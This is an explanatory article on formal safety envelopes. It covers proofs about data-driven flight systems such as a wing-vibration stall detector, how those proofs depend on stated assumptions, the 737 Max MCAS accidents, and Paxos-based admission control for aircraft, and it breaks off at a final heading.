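# Formal safety envelopes: which proven properties of a data-driven system hold under which assumptions

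## Why a proof about a data-driven system is conditional

A formal safety envelope is a set of system states, defined by explicit assumptions, for which the system is formally proven to have a stated property. Breese, Kopsaftopoulos and Varela (2019) introduced the term in *Towards proving runtime properties of data-driven systems using safety envelopes*, by analogy with an aircraft's performance envelope. They tried the idea on a program that uses wing sensors to detect when an aeroplane is likely to be stalling.

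The shorter phrase "safety envelope" is older. *Safety envelope for security* (Tiwari and colleagues, 2014) used it for a region, found by machine learning, that encloses a system's normal behaviour. Any state outside the region triggers an alarm.

### The performance envelope of an aircraft

An aircraft can fly safely only at some combinations of speed and altitude. On a chart with speed on the horizontal axis and altitude on the vertical, these combinations form a closed region called the performance envelope, or flight envelope. Flight Safety Foundation, in *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022), draws it with a stall boundary on the slow side, a top speed on the fast side and a maximum altitude above. An aircraft that leaves the envelope may stall or suffer structural damage. The stall boundary slopes to the right because air thins with height, so a wing has to move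 faster to produce the same lift. A speed that is ample near the ground can be too slow at 35,000 feet.

A pilot can tell from two instruments whether the aircraft is inside the region on the chart, which is much of the analogy's appeal. But the line on the chart can differ from the physical limit. The foundation gives the example of taxiing. A procedure may cap the speed at 30 knots as an aircraft turns off the runway, but the aircraft might lose directional control at 20 knots on ice, or only at 45 knots on a dry exit built for fast turn-offs.

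*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a boundary that depends on an unstated assumption. It specifies a takeoff region that ends at Mach 0.4, four tenths of the local speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during takeoff, so either the designers meant to exclude them, or they left out a requirement and will find out in service.

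### Stall, angle of attack and signal energy

The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a straight line from the wing's front edge to its back edge. Lift grows as the wing tilts up, until at some angle the air no longer follows the upper surface and lift falls away, which is called a stall. In *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues describe a stall as the lift dropping below the weight at higher angles of attack. A slow aircraft needs a larger angle to hold itself up, so stall forms the low-speed edge of the envelope.

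Airliners measure the angle of attack directly, with small vanes on the fuselage. The Rensselaer group works instead from the vibration of the wing, which it picks up with piezoelectric sensors, small discs that produce a voltage when something strains them. The raw signal is a jagged line, so the group reduces each second of it to a single number, the signal energy:

E = ∫ V(t)² dt, taken over one second,

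where V is the sensor voltage. Squaring makes upward and downward swings count alike, and a wing that shakes harder gives a larger E. (It is "energy" in the signal engineer's sense, in volts squared times seconds, and has nothing to do with joules.)

The group found the link between this number and stall by fitting a statistical model to signal energies from wind-tunnel recordings of a model wing. The recordings cover many combinations of airspeed and angle of attack, each of which counts as one flight state. The stall detector is therefore a data-driven system, one whose behaviour depends on a model fitted to measured data. Engineers specify and program what a function should do in conventional aviation software, but in machine-learned software, as Kaakai and colleagues put it, they infer the behaviour from data. The Rensselaer papers often speak of *dynamic* data-driven systems, which take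 in sensor data and update their models while they run.

### Testing, proving and model checking

Take an invented example, much simpler than stall detection. A program reads two angle-of-attack sensors and returns their average. Its engineers want to know that whenever both sensors are within 2° of the true angle, the average is too. They can test this on a thousand pairs of readings, or a million, and there will still be infinitely many pairs they haven't tried. Or they can prove it. Call the readings a and b and the true angle t:

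|(a + b)/2 − t| = |(a − t) + (b − t)|/2 ≤ (|a − t| + |b − t|)/2 ≤ (2 + 2)/2 = 2.

That line doesn't depend on particular values, so it covers every pair. Breese and colleagues likewise note that unit tests validate a system in finitely many configurations, while a proof can cover infinitely many, which matters for anything that involves continuous mechanics.

Anyone can check a one-line proof by eye, but proofs about working software are far longer and people make mistakes, so they use proof assistants. A proof assistant is a program that lets a person write a proof in a formal language and rejects any step that does not follow logically from the earlier ones. Examples include Agda, Coq and Athena, and some proof assistants can also search for parts of a proof automatically. The Rensselaer group wrote its stall-detection proofs in Agda.

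Model checking is a formal method whose advantage is that nobody has to write a proof. As Paul, Cruz and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Safety-Critical Aerospace Systems*, engineers describe the system as a finite set of states and the transitions between them, and a program explores every state the system can reach. If the property fails in any of them, the program returns a counterexample. However, the number of states can make this impractical. The wind-tunnel wing has 32 piezoelectric sensors, and even if each reading is rounded to one of ten levels, there are 10³² combinations.

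Engineers can raise that limit, for instance with model checkers that handle whole sets of states as formulas, or with statistical and bounded versions that explore only part of the space. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues point out that the statistical and bounded versions give a guarantee only for the part explored. Theorem proving avoids the limit because it reasons about constraints ("every reading is within 2° of the truth") instead of visiting states one by one, but it takes more work. Breese and colleagues concede that formal methods have traditionally meant much greater development cost, and Paul and colleagues add that someone has to know both the aircraft and the proof tools well.

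### What the proof takes as given

The theorem about the average guarantees its conclusion only if its premise about the sensors is true. A proof assistant can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premise, but it cannot confirm the premise because it has no access to the sensors. If one sensor reads 20° too high and the other is exact, the average is 10° off. The theorem is still true, but it is of no use on this flight. Paul and colleagues write that proofs developed before deployment "may cease to be valid at runtime" if operating conditions depart from the assumptions. Strictly, the proof remains valid, but it no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion about the aircraft in the air.

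A proof about a stall detector depends on more assumptions. The sensors have to work as they did when the engineers collected the data. The signal energies have to follow the kind of distribution the model uses, and Cruz-Camacho and colleagues state explicitly that an envelope guarantees nothing for a system that breaks those statistical assumptions. They also assume that every flight state is equally likely, which keeps the mathematics simple but is unrealistic, because an aircraft spends less time at a 17° angle of attack than at 3°.

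The group used computer simulations of the airflow to label each flight state as stalled or not stalled, so the proof also assumes that those simulations are accurate. Some evidence supports this, because the forces measured by a load cell under the wing agreed with the simulations. But the wind-tunnel runs varied only airspeed and angle of attack. Ice changes the angle at which a wing stalls, and those data don't cover iced wings.

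A proof also depends on conditions in the software. In *Towards Provably Correct Probabilistic Flight Systems*, Cruz-Camacho, Paul and colleagues define their envelope over the real numbers, but the program they generate from the proof computes with floating-point numbers, which only approximate real numbers. Paul and colleagues warn more generally that the code that runs can differ from the verified specification.

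Proofs about ordinary software are also conditional, because they assume that the compiler and processor work correctly. The data-driven case is harder because the proof is about a fitted model. Whether that model describes the wing and air as they are now is an empirical question that a proof cannot settle.

### The Boeing 737 Max 8 accidents

Paul and colleagues motivate their work with two crashes in which software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on false angle-of-attack readings. The engines of the Boeing 737 Max tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, so Boeing added MCAS to bring it down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the facts in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary reports of the two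 accident investigations. The original MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and just one of the plane's two sensors measured an angle of attack above a threshold.

On Lion Air flight 610, on October 29, 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right for the whole flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes, and the crew countered it until they could no longer do so fully. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on March 10, 2019, the left reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after liftoff, 59.2° above the right, and 157 people died. The *Preliminary Report* (2019) from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau also describes the recorded value as erroneous from shortly after takeoff.

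News accounts of the final Lion Air report disagree about the source of that sensor's error. Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, traces a 21° bias to the sensor's installation the day before the accident. The Los Angeles Times (2019), in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, places the miscalibration earlier, at a repair shop in Florida.

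Failing sensors do not fully explain the Lion Air crash, at least, although Paul and colleagues name them as the cause of both accidents. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports an Indonesian investigator's view that the crash had nine contributing factors and would not have happened if any one had been absent.

Nobody had a formal proof about MCAS, but Boeing's safety assessment was also conditional. It rated the hazard of an unintended stabilizer movement as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would promptly recognise and counter the movement. The NTSB identified this assumption as one of the problems. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading as the cause. The test pilots therefore never met the other effects of such a reading,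 which include a control column that shakes to warn of a stall and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The accident crews met all of these together, and the NTSB found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumption.

These two assumptions differ in whether a program can check them. A program can check many times a second whether two sensors agree to within a few degrees, and on the Lion Air aircraft they had disagreed by about 20° on the previous flight as well. No program can check in advance how a crew will respond. Breese and colleagues build on checks of the first kind. They turn the assumptions behind a proof into conditions on the system's state, and a monitor, a program that watches live data, reports which proved properties currently apply. The errors a check can detect still depend on the data it compares. A reading of 74.5° just after takeoff is absurd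 by itself, but detecting a steady error of 20° may well require a second sensor.

### Normal distributions and conditional probability

The Rensselaer model describes the signal energy in each flight state with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers fix the curve: the mean μ, where it peaks, and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Its height at a value x, the probability density, is

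f(x) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean, 95.4% within two and 99.7% within three. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues give a toy example with μ = 10 and σ = 1, where 95.4% of readings should lie between 8 and 12.

These percentages follow from the formula, but the evidence that the signal energies are normally distributed comes from the group's recordings, which lasted 90 seconds per flight state and gave about ninety one-second readings each. If the readings are normally distributed, only about one in four such recordings would include a reading beyond three standard deviations. Data like these can be fairly good evidence for the middle of the bell curve, but they are weak evidence for its far ends.

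Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). A stall detector needs the probability of stall given the reading x. Extend the toy case to two equally likely flight states, one not stalled with mean 10 and one stalled with mean 14, both with σ = 1. Then

P(stall | x) = f_stalled(x) / (f_stalled(x) + f_not stalled(x)).

A reading of 11 gives a probability of stall of about 2%, a reading of 12 gives exactly 50%, and 13 gives about 98%.

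For a reading of 30, the formula returns a probability of stall of almost exactly 100%, because 30 is nearer to 14 than to 10. Yet 30 is sixteen standard deviations above the stalled mean, so a broken sensor is a far better explanation than a stall. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that one of the two states produced the reading.

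## What a formal safety envelope consists of

A proof about the stall detector ought to leave out a reading like 30, because neither flight state plausibly produced it. Breese and colleagues exclude such readings by stating exactly which states of the system the proof covers. A formal safety envelope, as they set it up, has four parts:

- a set of possible states of the system
- a safe subset of those states, which explicit assumptions define
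- a property
- a proof that every state in the subset has the property.

The hypothetical program that averages two angle-of-attack sensors has all four components. Its states are triples (a, b, t) of the two readings and the true angle. The safe subset contains the triples in which both readings are within 2° of t. The property is that the average is also within 2° of t, and the proof is the one-line calculation.

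This would make a poor envelope in flight, though. Paul and colleagues define a formal safety envelope as a *computable* subset of the system's states, meaning a program can work out whether the current state belongs to it. No program can do this for the averaging example, because the aircraft has no independent measurement of t. A program could check whether a and b differ by more than 4°, which would mean at least one sensor is off by more than 2°. But if the sensors agree, they may both be wrong by the same amount.

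Paul and colleagues allow computable conditions about an interval of readings as well as yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a sensor's recent history passes a statistical test for normality.

### The 2019 stall example

In the stall example, a state is a pair (x, T), where x is the live signal energy, a single number, and T is the training data from the wind tunnel, a list of n numbers. Breese and colleagues write the classifier as a function m′ that takes x and T and returns either Stall or No Stall.

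From T they compute a set of distributions D(T), one for each recorded flight state. Each distribution d has a mean μ(d) and a standard deviation σ(d). The distributions from stalled flight states form a smaller set, S(T). The claim about "no stall" is then:

for every x and T, if (x, T) is in Safe, then m′(x, T) = No Stall.

A state (x, T) is in Safe when three conditions all hold:

1. every distribution d in D(T) is normal
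2. |x − μ(d)| > 3σ(d) for every d in S(T)
3. |x − μ(d)| < 3σ(d) for at least one d in D(T) that is not in S(T).

In words, the reading is atypical of every stalled state and typical of at least one non-stalled state. Without condition 3, the reading of 30 would qualify as "no stall" because it is far from the stalled mean.

For "stall", the stalled and non-stalled states swap roles. A state (x, T) is in Safe′ when every distribution is normal and x lies more than 3σ from the mean of every non-stalled state and within 3σ of the mean of at least one stalled state. The claim is that m′(x, T) = Stall for every state in Safe′.

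In the toy case, the non-stalled state has mean 10 and the stalled state has mean 14, both with σ = 1. Readings between 7 and 11 meet the conditions for "no stall", and readings between 13 and 17 meet the conditions for "stall".

| Signal energy x | Distance from non-stalled mean | Distance from stalled mean | Guaranteed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4σ | 8σ | none |
| 9 | 1σ | 5σ | No Stall |
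| 12 | 2σ | 2σ | none |
| 13.5 | 3.5σ | 0.5σ | Stall |
| 30 | 20σ | 16σ | none |

The training data counts as part of the system's state because engineers may refit the model, perhaps during a flight, and the classifier can then give a different answer to the same x. The claim covers every T, so after a refit they don't have to redo the proof, only check the three conditions against the new distributions. If a refit moved the stalled mean from 14 to 13, the "no stall" interval would shrink from 7–11 to 7–10, and a reading of 10.5 would lose its guarantee.

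In the slides from their 2019 talk, Breese and colleagues introduce the claim as something they "wish to prove", and in the abstract of their paper they describe a "partial verification" of the stall detector. The slides also include proofs in Athena and Coq, but only of a building block, which is that the sum of two independent normal variables is normal.

The claim is true if m′ applies the 3σ rules directly, but it can be false if m′ picks the more probable class, and the formula doesn't specify which m′ does. Suppose the non-stalled state has mean 10 and σ = 1, and the stalled state has mean 13 and σ = 0.1. A reading of 12.69 is 3.1 standard deviations from the stalled mean and 2.69 from the non-stalled one, so it meets the conditions for "no stall". But the stalled curve is so narrow and tall that the conditional-probability formula gives about a 75% probability of stall. The group's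 later definition avoids this problem because it also requires the class to be probable enough.

### States that neither subset contains

No state can be in both Safe and Safe′. If (x, T) is in Safe, then by condition 3, x lies within 3σ of the mean of some non-stalled state, but Safe′ requires x to lie more than 3σ from the mean of every non-stalled state. If the sets did overlap, the two claims together would require the classifier to return both Stall and No Stall for the same input.

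The two subsets also leave gaps. A state can fall outside both in four ways:

- One of the distributions is not normal. Then no reading has a guarantee, however ordinary it is. A single bad flight state among hundreds is enough, because condition 1 applies to all of D(T).
- The reading is typical of a stalled state and of a non-stalled state, like the 12 in the table.
- The reading is typical of no state at all, like the 30. Such readings can also lie between states. If the stalled mean were 20, a reading of 15 would be five standard deviations from both.
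- The reading lies exactly 3σ from a mean that decides the matter. A reading of 11 in the toy case is exactly 3σ from the stalled mean, and condition 2 requires more than 3σ. This would almost never happen with a perfectly continuous measurement, but it can happen when software rounds its readings.

Condition 1 is also the hardest to check. The formula requires each distribution to be normal, but a program has only a finite sample from each and can at best test whether that sample looks normal. Breese and colleagues acknowledge this "disconnect between formal assumption and validation process".

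### The classifier's output and the wing

The guarantee is about m′(x, T), the label the classifier returns, and its formula doesn't refer to the wing. If the claim holds and (x, T) is in Safe, the classifier returns No Stall even if the wing is stalled or covered in ice.

A pilot wants to know whether the wing is stalled. For that, someone also has to show that the wing is not stalled when the state is in Safe and the classifier returns No Stall. This requires evidence about the sensors, the wing and the air.

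The envelope includes the assumptions that the sensors work and that the airflow simulations labelled the flight states correctly. The wing must also be in one of the recorded flight states, or close enough to one. The group recorded data only at whole-number angles and airspeeds, so there is no entry for an angle of 7.5°. They also held airspeed and angle constant during each recording, but at least one of them usually changes as an aircraft approaches a stall.

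The fitted distributions must describe the wing that is flying. The group fitted them to data from a prototype wing with a 0.86-metre span in a low-turbulence wind tunnel.

Even if all of this holds, the label can be wrong. In the toy case, a stalled wing produces a reading below 11 about 0.13% of the time, or about once every twelve minutes at one reading per second. When this happens, the state is in Safe and the classifier returns No Stall, as the claim requires, even though the wing is stalled.

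The share of "no stall" labels that are wrong also depends on how common stalls are. If the toy wing spent half its time stalled, about 0.16% of the readings in the "no stall" interval would come from a stalled wing. If it spent 1% of its time stalled, the figure would be about 0.0016%. The formulas don't specify how much time a real aircraft spends stalled, so the operator would have to supply that number.

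The group's later theorems are similarly limited. In their 2023 paper, whose title includes the words "Provably Accurate State Classification", Cruz-Camacho and colleagues used Agda to prove theorems that relate definitions to one another and to the program. One theorem establishes that the program accepts a reading as typical exactly when it falls inside the interval around some flight state's mean. This rules out a coding mistake that would undermine everything built on that check, but it does not establish how often the label matches the wing's actual state. They estimate accuracy separately, using the fitted distributions instead of a fresh set of recordings, so the estimate is reliable only if the model is.

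### The general definition

In 2020 Cruz-Camacho and colleagues gave a more compact definition. A safety envelope for the signal energy is the set

ξ = {x ∈ ℝ : P(M, Π, x) is true},

that is, all the signal energies x for which a statement P is true, given a model M and parameters Π. In the stall example, M is the collection of flight states, each with its normal distribution and its label of stalled or not stalled. The parameters are numbers that the user chooses, such as how many standard deviations from the mean still count as typical. The training data no longer appear as part of the state because they have gone into M. The envelope is therefore a set of points on a line, usually one or more intervals, and it has to be recomputed whenever M changes.

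Their first illustration, which they call slightly contrived, is the single bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, written N(10, 1). The statement P is that the reading falls within the central 95.4% interval, with the 95.4% as the parameter, so the envelope is [8, 12]. (The paper's text counts 8 and 12 themselves as inside, while the Agda code printed later in it uses strict inequalities and would leave them out.)

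The 2020 definition is structured differently from the 2019 one. Breese and colleagues had a condition, membership of Safe, and a separate conclusion, that the classifier returns No Stall, and a proof was meant to show that the first implied the second. In the 2020 definition, the envelope is the set on which P is true. If a reading lies in [8, 12], it lies within two standard deviations of 10, but this implies nothing about the wing or a classifier. One must still prove that a program meant to compute P does so.

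Anyone who wants a guarantee about stall therefore has to write it into P. For their stall envelope, Cruz-Camacho and colleagues use the statement that the reading is typical of at least one flight state and that the model gives either "stall" or "no stall" a high enough probability.

In 2023 the group generalised the definition again. The measurement x can now be a list of readings from several sensors, the labels need not be about stall, and P can be any statement that is true or false of each measurement. One of their examples is whether a signal energy of 3.8 can identify, with 99% certainty, the flight state that produced it. They call the set of measurements for which P is true a region of interest.

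The stall envelope combines two regions of interest, one for "stall" and one for "no stall". One of the published theorems joins the two conditions with the symbol for "and". No reading can satisfy both, so the envelope would be empty if the theorem were taken literally. The rest of the theorem makes sense if the symbol should be "or".

### Testing the aircraft analogy

Cruz-Camacho and colleagues treat the region where a classification is correct by their two criteria as the counterpart of the region where an aircraft can fly safely. The two regions are less alike in what sets their boundaries and what happens outside them.

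The Flight Safety Foundation calls the performance envelope objective, because the laws of aerodynamics determine it and it exists whether or not anyone understands it. People determine a formal envelope by choosing assumptions and proving something from them. If Breese and colleagues had chosen 2σ instead of 3σ, the "no stall" interval in the toy case would run from 8 to 12 instead of 7 to 11, even though the wing and the air would be the same. A new proof that needed weaker assumptions could also enlarge a formal envelope.

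The foundation describes the chance of preventing an accident as limited once an aircraft has left its performance envelope. A system that leaves a formal envelope loses a guarantee but may still be safe. In the N(10, 1) example, a healthy system produces a reading outside [8, 12] about once every 22 readings.

A system can also be inside its formal envelope and in serious danger. The stall envelopes of 2020 and 2023 include the readings that the model classifies as stalls with high confidence. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues write in 2023 that envelopes define "safety regions where the system should be constrained to operate", but this can only be good advice for the "no stall" part of the envelope.

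A formal envelope more closely resembles what the foundation calls operational limits, such as the 30-knot cap on taxiing, which can be stricter or looser than the physical limit. An approach that is much too fast by an airline's criteria may still end safely on a very long, dry runway with a strong headwind, while one that meets every limit may carry more risk than the airline accepts on a short, wet runway with a tailwind. A formal envelope can likewise exclude safe states and, when an assumption is false, include unsafe ones.

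The foundation says such mismatches can arise because a limit is based on an inaccurate assumption or leaves out a significant parameter, as the wind-tunnel data leave out ice. The same explanations apply to formal envelopes. But a formal envelope has an advantage over most operational limits, because the people who write it have to state their assumptions, and a proof assistant can check the reasoning from those assumptions to the property.

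### Safety envelopes and correctness envelopes

The "safety" in "formal safety envelope" is a technical term from computer science. It means that nothing bad ever happens, while "progress" means that something desirable happens, as Paul and colleagues explain in a footnote. For example, a program that never answers has the safety property of never giving a wrong answer, but it makes no progress.

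The group has also defined envelopes for progress. In *Dynamic Data-Driven Formal Progress Envelopes for Distributed Algorithms*, Paul, Kopsaftopoulos and colleagues (2020) divide a system's states into regions where a proof of progress holds and regions where it does not. They demonstrate the approach on Paxos, a procedure that computers on a network use to agree on a single value.

Paul, Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Formal Correctness Envelopes for Dynamic Data-Driven Aerospace Systems*, use the broader term "formal correctness envelope" for the operating conditions under which guarantees about a system's properties hold, whether or not they are safety properties. A safety envelope is then a correctness envelope for a safety property. The group does not always keep the two terms apart, and its web list, *Publications about 'Safety envelopes'*, includes the chapter on correctness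 envelopes. The earlier papers call the program that checks live data a sentinel, and the 2023 stall paper calls it a monitor.

Each envelope covers one property under its own assumptions, so an aircraft can be well inside one envelope and outside another at the same time.

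## Grouping properties by the assumptions they need

Most verified systems have several proved properties, and the proofs seldom need the same assumptions. Breese and colleagues present the envelope as a way to organise properties so that it is clear "which properties hold under which assumptions". The simplest way to do that is to list pairs (A, P), each meaning that someone has proved property P from assumption A.

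Each assumption picks out the set of states in which it is true, and that set is the envelope for the pair. In a state s, the guarantees in force are

G(s) = {P : (A, P) is on the list and A is true at s}.

Take the program that averages two angle-of-attack readings. Call the readings a and b, the true angle t and the average m.

| Assumption | Proved property |
|---|---|
| none | m lies between a and b |
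| a and b differ by at most 4° | m is within 2° of each reading |
| a and b differ by at most 4°, and at least one is within 2° of t | m is within 4° of t |
| a and b are both within 2° of t | m is within 2° of t |
| a and b are both within 1° of t | m is within 1° of t |

Suppose the true angle is 5° and the sensors read 5° and 8°. The average, 6.5°, is off by 1.5°, but the list guarantees only that the error is at most 4°, because one sensor is off by 3°. If the sensors read 5° and 25°, a gap like the one on the Lion Air flight, the list guarantees only that the average lies between the two readings.

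### Rules for the list

Every property proved under an assumption also holds under any stronger assumption. If both sensors are within 1° of the truth, they are also within 2° of it and differ by at most 2°, so all five properties hold. In general, if A′ implies A, the envelope for A′ lies inside the envelope for A, so any property that holds throughout the envelope for A also holds throughout the envelope for A′. However, the state with the most guarantees is also the hardest to stay in.

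Two properties both hold wherever their envelopes overlap. The overlap can be empty, as it is for the "stall" and "no stall" subsets of 2019. If two pairs have the same property but different assumptions, the property holds wherever either assumption is true, so proving a property again under different assumptions can still be useful.

Overlaps get less reliable when the assumptions are uncertain. In their 2021 chapter, Paul and colleagues want monitors to report which properties a system can guarantee "and with how much confidence". If each of two assumptions has at most a 5% chance of being false, there is at least a 90% chance that both are true. With twenty such assumptions, the same calculation gives a lower bound of zero for the chance that all are true.

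Adding a pair to the list can only add guarantees, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone proves something else. People sometimes have to withdraw a pair because they find a mistake in its proof. They may also discover that a pair's assumptions contradict each other, in which case the pair is still true but its envelope is empty.

When a component changes, engineers need new proofs only where the old ones used assumptions about that component. If they replace the angle sensors, the properties in the first two rows of the table still hold, because neither depends on t. The other three are still theorems, but the engineers need to find out how accurate the new sensors are before relying on those results.

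Changing the program itself takes more work, because every row has to be checked again. If the program returns the larger reading instead of the average, two of the rows become false. With readings of 5° and 9°, it returns 9°, which is 4° from the other reading, and if the true angle is 3°, the output has an error of 6°.

This last rule also relies on the engineers having recorded everything each proof depends on. If they missed something, the list won't show that a change to it affects the proof.

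### Admitting aircraft to a shared airspace

The same rules apply to a much larger system that Paul and colleagues study, in which aircraft coordinate without a human controller. Their collection of techniques is called ASSURE (Analysis of Safety-Critical Systems Using Formal Methods-Based Runtime Evaluation), and one of its main applications is decentralised admission control. Some aircraft, the owners, already have permission to fly through a block of airspace, and their flight plans keep them safely apart. Another aircraft, a candidate, plans a route that avoids all the owners and asks them for permission to enter.

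Candidates don't take each other's plans into account, so the owners may admit only one at a time. If some owners admitted one candidate while the rest admitted another, the two might fly plans that avoid every owner but not each other.

The scheme first uses a planner named *solve* to choose a ground speed for each segment of the candidate's route. Paul and colleagues proved that if *solve* returns a complete set of speeds, adding the new plan keeps the whole set of plans safe, and that if it returns an incomplete set, no valid assignment exists. The proof assumes constant ground speed within each segment. A protocol called Synod then chooses one candidate, and the Two-Phase Acknowledge Protocol (TAP) sends the result to every aircraft concerned.

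One program's property supplies an assumption for another. TAP delivers the current owners' plans that *solve* needs, and Synod provides the single result that TAP needs to deliver. The group used Athena for *solve* and Synod but a different proof system, TLAPS, for TAP, so neither tool checks the step that joins the theorems.

### Why Synod never agrees on two values

Synod is the core of the Paxos agreement procedure. Some of the agents are proposers, here the candidates, and some are acceptors, here the owners, who vote. A quorum is a group of acceptors large enough to decide, such as a majority, and any two quorums must have at least one member in common. An attempt to reach agreement goes as follows:

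1. A proposer picks a number that nobody else uses and sends it to a quorum.
2. Each acceptor that has not already answered a higher number promises to ignore lower ones. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if any.
3. Once the whole quorum has promised, the proposer sends a value. This has to be the value from the highest-numbered proposal that anyone reported. The proposer may choose freely only if nobody reported one.
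4. Each acceptor votes for the value unless it has answered a higher number in the meantime. If the whole quorum votes for it, the value is chosen.

Three acceptors, A, B and C, vote on which aircraft to admit, and any two of them form a quorum. A and B vote to admit aircraft X under proposal number 1. Aircraft Y then sends number 2 to B and C. B reports its vote for X, so Y has to propose X instead of itself, and in doing so learns that X has been admitted. Y then plans a new route around X and starts again.

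This argument doesn't depend on timing. Messages can arrive late, twice or never, and aircraft can crash, but B is still in both quorums and still reports its vote. The argument does assume that B's report arrives as B sent it. If a fault changed the report to "nothing accepted yet", Y would propose itself, B and C would vote for it, and the owners would have admitted two aircraft, each with a plan that doesn't account for the other. The same would happen if B crashed and lost the record of its vote, so Synod also assumes storage that survives a crash.

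More proofs support this guarantee than any other in this scheme. *Verification of Eventual Consensus in Synod Using a Failure-Aware Actor Model* (Paul, Agha and colleagues, 2021) lists a hand-written proof for Paxos and machine-checked proofs for Paxos and several related protocols. The paper's own theorem is about whether Synod ever reaches agreement.

### What eventual agreement needs

Synod can run forever without choosing a value. For example, one proposer collects promises for number 1, another collects promises for number 2 before the first can get its votes, the first comes back with number 3, and so on. If aircraft can fail and messages can take arbitrarily long, nobody can tell a slow aircraft from one that has failed, and a result by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson shows that agreement is then impossible to guarantee.

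Paul, Agha and colleagues therefore also assume that at some point a nonfaulty proposer sends a number to a quorum of nonfaulty acceptors, that no higher number interrupts it, and that the messages between them eventually arrive. A nonfaulty agent may crash as long as it recovers whenever it has something to do. With five acceptors and majority quorums, two acceptors can fail permanently, as can all but one of the proposers.

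They proved that, under these conditions, some proposer will eventually learn that its proposal has been chosen. The proof is about 6,000 lines of Athena and has one lemma for collecting the promises and another for collecting the votes. As far as they know, it is the first machine-checked proof of eventual progress in Synod.

The theorem assumes that some proposal goes uninterrupted, so it does not show that the endless overtaking stops. The paper argues for this assumption in prose, from a fairness principle under which a condition that keeps getting the chance to become true eventually does. According to a footnote, the formal proof does not use this principle. The formulas as printed are also stricter than the English, because a number counts as uninterrupted only if no higher number interrupts it in *any* fair run of the system, not just the current one.

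The proof also assumes that no messages are lost, whereas Synod's guarantee of a single value holds however many are lost. Paul and colleagues identify this assumption as something to improve, since agreement needs only some of the messages to arrive.

They concede that conditions on the future behaviour of agents are quite strong. No monitor can check these conditions, because the current state doesn't determine whether a proposal with a higher number will interrupt another. The pair (A, P) still makes sense if s stands for a whole run instead of a moment. But this envelope isn't computable, so it doesn't meet the group's own definition.

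Paxos usually avoids the overtaking by electing a leader, the only agent allowed to make proposals. Paul and colleagues note that the leader's conditions are a special case of theirs, so by the rule about stronger assumptions, their theorem also holds for a system with a working leader. The weaker assumption is useful because electing a leader is itself an agreement problem, so a proof that aircraft will agree is circular if it assumes they have already agreed on a leader.

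The group tested whether its assumptions contradict each other, because it used an automatic prover, SPASS, for many of the small steps, and such a prover can derive anything from inconsistent premises. Before each use, the group tried to prove "false" from the same premises with SPASS, and the attempt failed almost instantly every time. This is good evidence that no contradiction makes the envelope empty, though it doesn't show that any real network of aircraft is inside it.

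### What timely agreement needs

Paul and colleagues say that eventual progress alone is insufficient for urban air traffic, where an aircraft cannot circle forever while the others vote. They leave proving a time limit for Synod to future work, but the group has proved one for TAP in Paul, Patterson and Varela (2021), *Formal Guarantees of Timely Progress for Distributed Knowledge Propagation*.

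TAP is easier because the number of messages is fixed. The sender tells every recipient the new set of owners and waits for all of them to confirm. It then tells every recipient that all the others know, and again waits for all the replies. Each recipient therefore accounts for four messages, or 4R for R recipients. In Synod a proposer may have to retry any number of times, so the same sum has no fixed number of terms.

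In the worst case, the messages go one after another, and the total time is the sum of 4R transmission delays and 4R processing delays. Neither has an upper limit, so the bound can only be probabilistic, and it needs a distribution for each kind of delay.

For transmission, the model has a source that can hand copies of a message to other aircraft, which deliver it when they come within range of the destination. Say M aircraft carry the message, including the source, and each meets the destination after an exponentially distributed time with rate λ. A given carrier has failed to deliver by time t with probability e^(−λt). The message is still undelivered only if all M have failed, so

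P(delivered by time t) = 1 − e^(−λMt).

If 20 aircraft carry the message and each meets the destination every ten seconds on average, the mean delay is half a second.

Each aircraft processes its messages in a single queue. If messages arrive at rate λₐ and the aircraft can process them at rate μ, the time from arrival to completion is exponentially distributed with rate μ − λₐ. For an aircraft that can process ten messages a second, this time averages half a second when eight arrive per second and two seconds when 9.5 arrive.

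The theorem combines the two totals. Suppose the transmission delays add up to at most 3 seconds and the processing delays to at most 2 seconds, each with 99% probability. If the two totals are independent, TAP finishes within 5 seconds with at least 98% probability. A candidate can then plan a flight that starts after 5 seconds.

All of this depends on many statistical assumptions, which Paul and colleagues took from theory, not from recorded flights. Some look doubtful. The delivery formula treats every relay as already carrying a copy, ignoring the time the source needs to meet the relays, so it may underestimate the delivery time. The model also assumes that relays keep undelivered messages indefinitely. Finally, it assumes that processing delays are independent, although TAP's replies may well reach the sender together and queue.

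The group is still working on admission control. Its web list *Publications about 'Paxos'* includes a 2026 conference paper by Dhodapkar, Smidt and colleagues on agreement among aircraft. That paper's keywords include machine learning and Bayesian optimisation but not formal verification, which is a keyword of the 2020 and 2021 papers.

### Progress envelopes and adjustable proofs

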